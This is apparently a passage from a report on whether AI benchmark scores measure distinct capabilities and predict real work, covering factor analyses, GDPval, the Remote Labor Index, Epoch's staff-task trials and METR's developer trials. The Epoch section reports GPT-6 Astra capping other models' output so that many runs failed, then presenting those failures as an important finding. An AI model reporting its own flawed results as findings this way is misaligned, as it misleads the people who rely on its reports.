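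An experiment would be more informative. A developer could train a model further on facts alone, then give it tests of knowledge and reasoning. If its knowledge scores rose and its reasoning scores did not, the tests could distinguish the two abilities, even if their scores correlate closely across existing models.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the usual ways of summarising benchmark scores confuse a language model's capability with its size. Social scientists have applied factor models designed for people, which ignore size, so the main factor tends to become a stand-in for it. Computer scientists have instead reduced the scores to a few components that capture as much of the variation as possible, including random error. The main component also tracks size, and the components fit the existing benchmarks too closely to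 predict scores on new ones well.

Kearns proposes a model in which size affects capabilities, and capabilities affect scores along with random error:

size → capabilities → scores ← error

This model fitted results from a public leaderboard better than an ordinary factor model did, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the computer scientists' method. Zhu reports that one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation in an ordinary factor analysis from the same study. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from .64 to .48, so size explains some of the overlap, but most of it remains.

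### Whether work benchmarks measure something of their own

Some newer benchmarks consist of tasks that resemble paid work. The best known, OpenAI's GDPval, covers 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations (*GDPval*, 2025). If such benchmarks only measure the general factor again, they add little to ordinary exams. Zhu tested whether they do in two ways, using results from a public leaderboard run by the firm Artificial Analysis.

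The data covered 421 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as a particular level of reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks were about work: a set of command-line tasks, a set of banking tasks, a test of using software tools, and GDPval. The main results come from only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead.

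In the structural test, Zhu looked for a factor that the work benchmarks share and the others lack. Zhu rescaled each of the 12 benchmarks to a variance of 1, for a total variance of 12. The largest component accounted for 9.53 of that total, or 79%, and the next for only 0.91. Zhu then generated random scores for the same number of configurations and benchmarks. The second component accounted for 1.57 or less in 95% of these data sets. The real second component was smaller than that, so Zhu kept only one factor.

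Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Zhu subtracted the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicts, then repeated the analysis. Again only one factor passed, so the work benchmarks had no factor of their own.

Zhu also extracted three factors, even though the rule allowed only one. All four work benchmarks then depended mainly on the same factor. But so did a general-knowledge test that penalises wrong answers, and it depended on that factor more strongly than two of the work benchmarks did. The factor would therefore be hard to describe as economic ability.

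In the predictive test, Zhu checked whether several factors predict a work benchmark better than a single average does. Zhu set aside one work benchmark and summarised the other 11 in two ways, as a plain average and as scores on three factors. Zhu then divided the 96 configurations into five groups, fitted a prediction formula to four of them and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the one tested. Zhu recalculated the factors each time so that the configurations being predicted could not influence them.

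The average accounted for 77% of the variation in the work benchmarks, and the three factors for 81%. The three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the error that the average had left. The improvement was almost the same when Zhu used only one configuration of each model.

Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better, by an average of 0.048. The extra factors therefore capture smaller differences among benchmarks of all kinds, rather than anything special about paid work.

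### A result that depends on the formula

These improvements come from ridge regression, which adds up weighted scores while keeping the weights small. Elastic net, a similar method, gave nearly the same result. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which predict through a series of tests, such as whether a score is above a certain level. With these methods, three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 in one case and 0.18 in the other.

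Zhu had not decided in advance which method would count, so the reversal weakens the finding. But it probably doesn't mean that the extra factors contain no useful information. The tree methods predicted less accurately than ridge regression even from the average alone, and they need more data to make good use of several inputs.

Zhu's method of calculating the factor scores may also have disadvantaged the trees. It removes much of what the three factors have in common, so the scores have to be added together to recover general ability. Ridge regression does this easily, but a tree has to approximate the sum by splitting on one score at a time. Consistent with this explanation, the score for the first factor alone accounted for only 11% of the variation in the work benchmarks, compared with 77% for a plain average.

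### Why the two tests can disagree

A factor passes the structural test only if it accounts for a lot of variation, but a predictive test can detect a skill that accounts for much less and that only a few benchmarks share.

Suppose that two of 12 benchmarks share an extra skill and correlate .89 with each other, while every other pair correlates .79, the average in Zhu's data. The second component would then account for only 0.29 units of variation. Testing more models would lower the threshold for chance from 1.57 towards 1, but never below it, so the structural test would miss the extra skill however many models Zhu included.

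If we predict one of those two benchmarks from the average of the other 11, the squared error is 0.211. If we also give the benchmark's partner its own weight, the error falls to 0.168. That improvement of 0.043 is close to what Zhu found, even though the structural test detects only one factor.

The predictive test shows that the 11 benchmarks Zhu kept contain more information than their average does. It doesn't show that the one Zhu set aside adds anything. The better those 11 predict a benchmark, the less anyone learns by running it. To find out whether a work benchmark is worth running, a tester would have to check whether adding it improves predictions of something outside the leaderboard.

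Zhu recommends that developers of new benchmarks run both tests. A benchmark that fails both may only be measuring general progress again, or it may be measuring something new that no existing benchmark can predict. Zhu accepts that a benchmark of the second kind would need an outside criterion.

### From benchmarks to work

Other benchmarks can predict a model's GDPval scores well but predict its usefulness at work much less well. The three factors' predictions correlate about .90 (the square root of .81) with the work benchmarks. If a work benchmark correlated .7 with a model's usefulness to an employer, the correlation between the factors' predictions and usefulness could be anywhere from about .32 to .94.

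In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tried to predict GDPval results with cheaper tests. They had a language model write requests as if it were a worker in each of 43 GDPval occupations. Ten AI models answered the requests, and another language model graded the answers. Within an occupation, the models' ranking on these tests correlated .67 on average with their ranking on GDPval. In most comparisons, the new tests predicted GDPval results at least as well as general benchmarks did.

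This is useful evidence that a cheap test can replace an expensive one. Writing the new requests cost less than $1,000, while Wan and colleagues estimate that writing GDPval's cost more than $500,000. But with only ten models, a correlation of .67 for one occupation has a margin of error from about .1 to .9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than it seems to, because the same ten models appear in all of them.

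Another result from Wan and colleagues suggests that the method of testing matters more than the type of work. For 20 work activities, they compared tests made from artificial requests with tests made from real users' requests. The artificial tests correlated .67 on average with the tests of the same activities made from real requests, but .86 with artificial tests of 20 different activities.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

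The Remote Labor Index comes closer to real work by giving AI agents complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analyses. It measures the share of projects that they complete at least as well as a professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best score rose from 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5.

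Ordinary benchmark scores rose over the same period, so they matched the direction of change, but they were a poor guide to how well models did on the freelance projects. In late 2025, models that did better than most people on many exams still failed at least 97% of the projects. The fact that both results improved is also weak evidence that benchmarks predict work, because any two things that increase over the same year will correlate. Some of the improvement on the projects by July also came from better software for running the models, which the researchers introduced along with the newer models.

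The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models' work on every task would still have needed revision.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It capped their output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Although this mistake ruined the conclusion, a benchmark with separate marks for code, analysis and writing might have given it a good total.

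Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates chart-making. Removing tasks that models have mastered lowers the average score, so the 65% understates how much of the original work models can do.

Epoch's follow-up in November covered six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee. The index may still rank the models correctly, since even the best-ranked model can fall short of what an employer needs. Epoch is also a single employer with unusual work, so other employers might find more or fewer tasks that the models can do.

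Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to correlate with real usefulness. But they point out that the benchmarks' tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A model could therefore do very well on them without being able to do a whole job, because workers often have to find out what the task is.

### Developers with and without AI

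METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured usefulness more directly in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

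METR then had an AI agent attempt 18 tasks from such projects on its own. The agent's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use without further work. The tests checked whether the code worked, but not other things the projects' maintainers cared about, such as documentation. Many coding benchmarks rely on such tests.

A second trial, with newer tools, began later in 2025. The programmers who returned from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Both trials used much weaker models than those available in late 2026, so they are better evidence that there is a gap between benchmarks and work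 than of its current size.

### The case for a single index

Epoch's index puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 points on this scale and Fable 5.1 scores 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

There is a strong case for using an index to choose a good model for general use. The gain from selection is proportional to the correlation between the predictor and the outcome. In Zhu's data, the plain average correlated about .88 with the work benchmarks, and the three-factor predictions about .90. Choosing models by the average would therefore give about 88% of the gain from choosing by the work benchmarks themselves, and the extra factors would raise this only to about 90%. For most buyers, that improvement wouldn't justify a more complicated system.

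An average also depends less on the faults of any one benchmark. In related work on the price of AI, Zhu removed the benchmarks suspected of contamination, and the ranking of the models hardly changed (rank correlation .998).

But a buyer normally chooses among current models rather than all those of the past two years. Suppose the average and a work benchmark correlate .88, and each correlates .7 with release date. Among models released at the same time, the two would correlate about .76. The correlation would fall further if the buyer considered only the leading models, because of range restriction.

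### The case for separate measures

A general index can also rank the wrong model first for a particular job. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the general index and scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on Epoch's software engineering index. A software company that relied on the general index would have chosen the model that scored lower on software engineering.

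The result also depends on which benchmarks go into the index. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 40% of benchmarking effort goes to subjects such as mathematics and coding, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of American jobs. Averaging more benchmarks with the same emphasis would make an index more reliable but no more relevant to other work.

An index of AI capability relies on correlations between benchmark scores, and these may not last. Capabilities have improved together partly because developers have made models larger and trained them on more data of every kind. If a developer trained a model mainly for mathematics, its mathematics score would be a worse guide to its other abilities than the same score from an ordinary model. Chess programs are an extreme case, since they play very well but can do nothing else.

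Separate measures matter most for safety. A regulator can't tell whether a model is biased from its general capability, and a test described as measuring bias may not be enough either. If accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ mostly reflects reasoning, a company that publishes only that score will appear to reduce bias whenever it releases a model that reasons better, even if the model treats people no more fairly.
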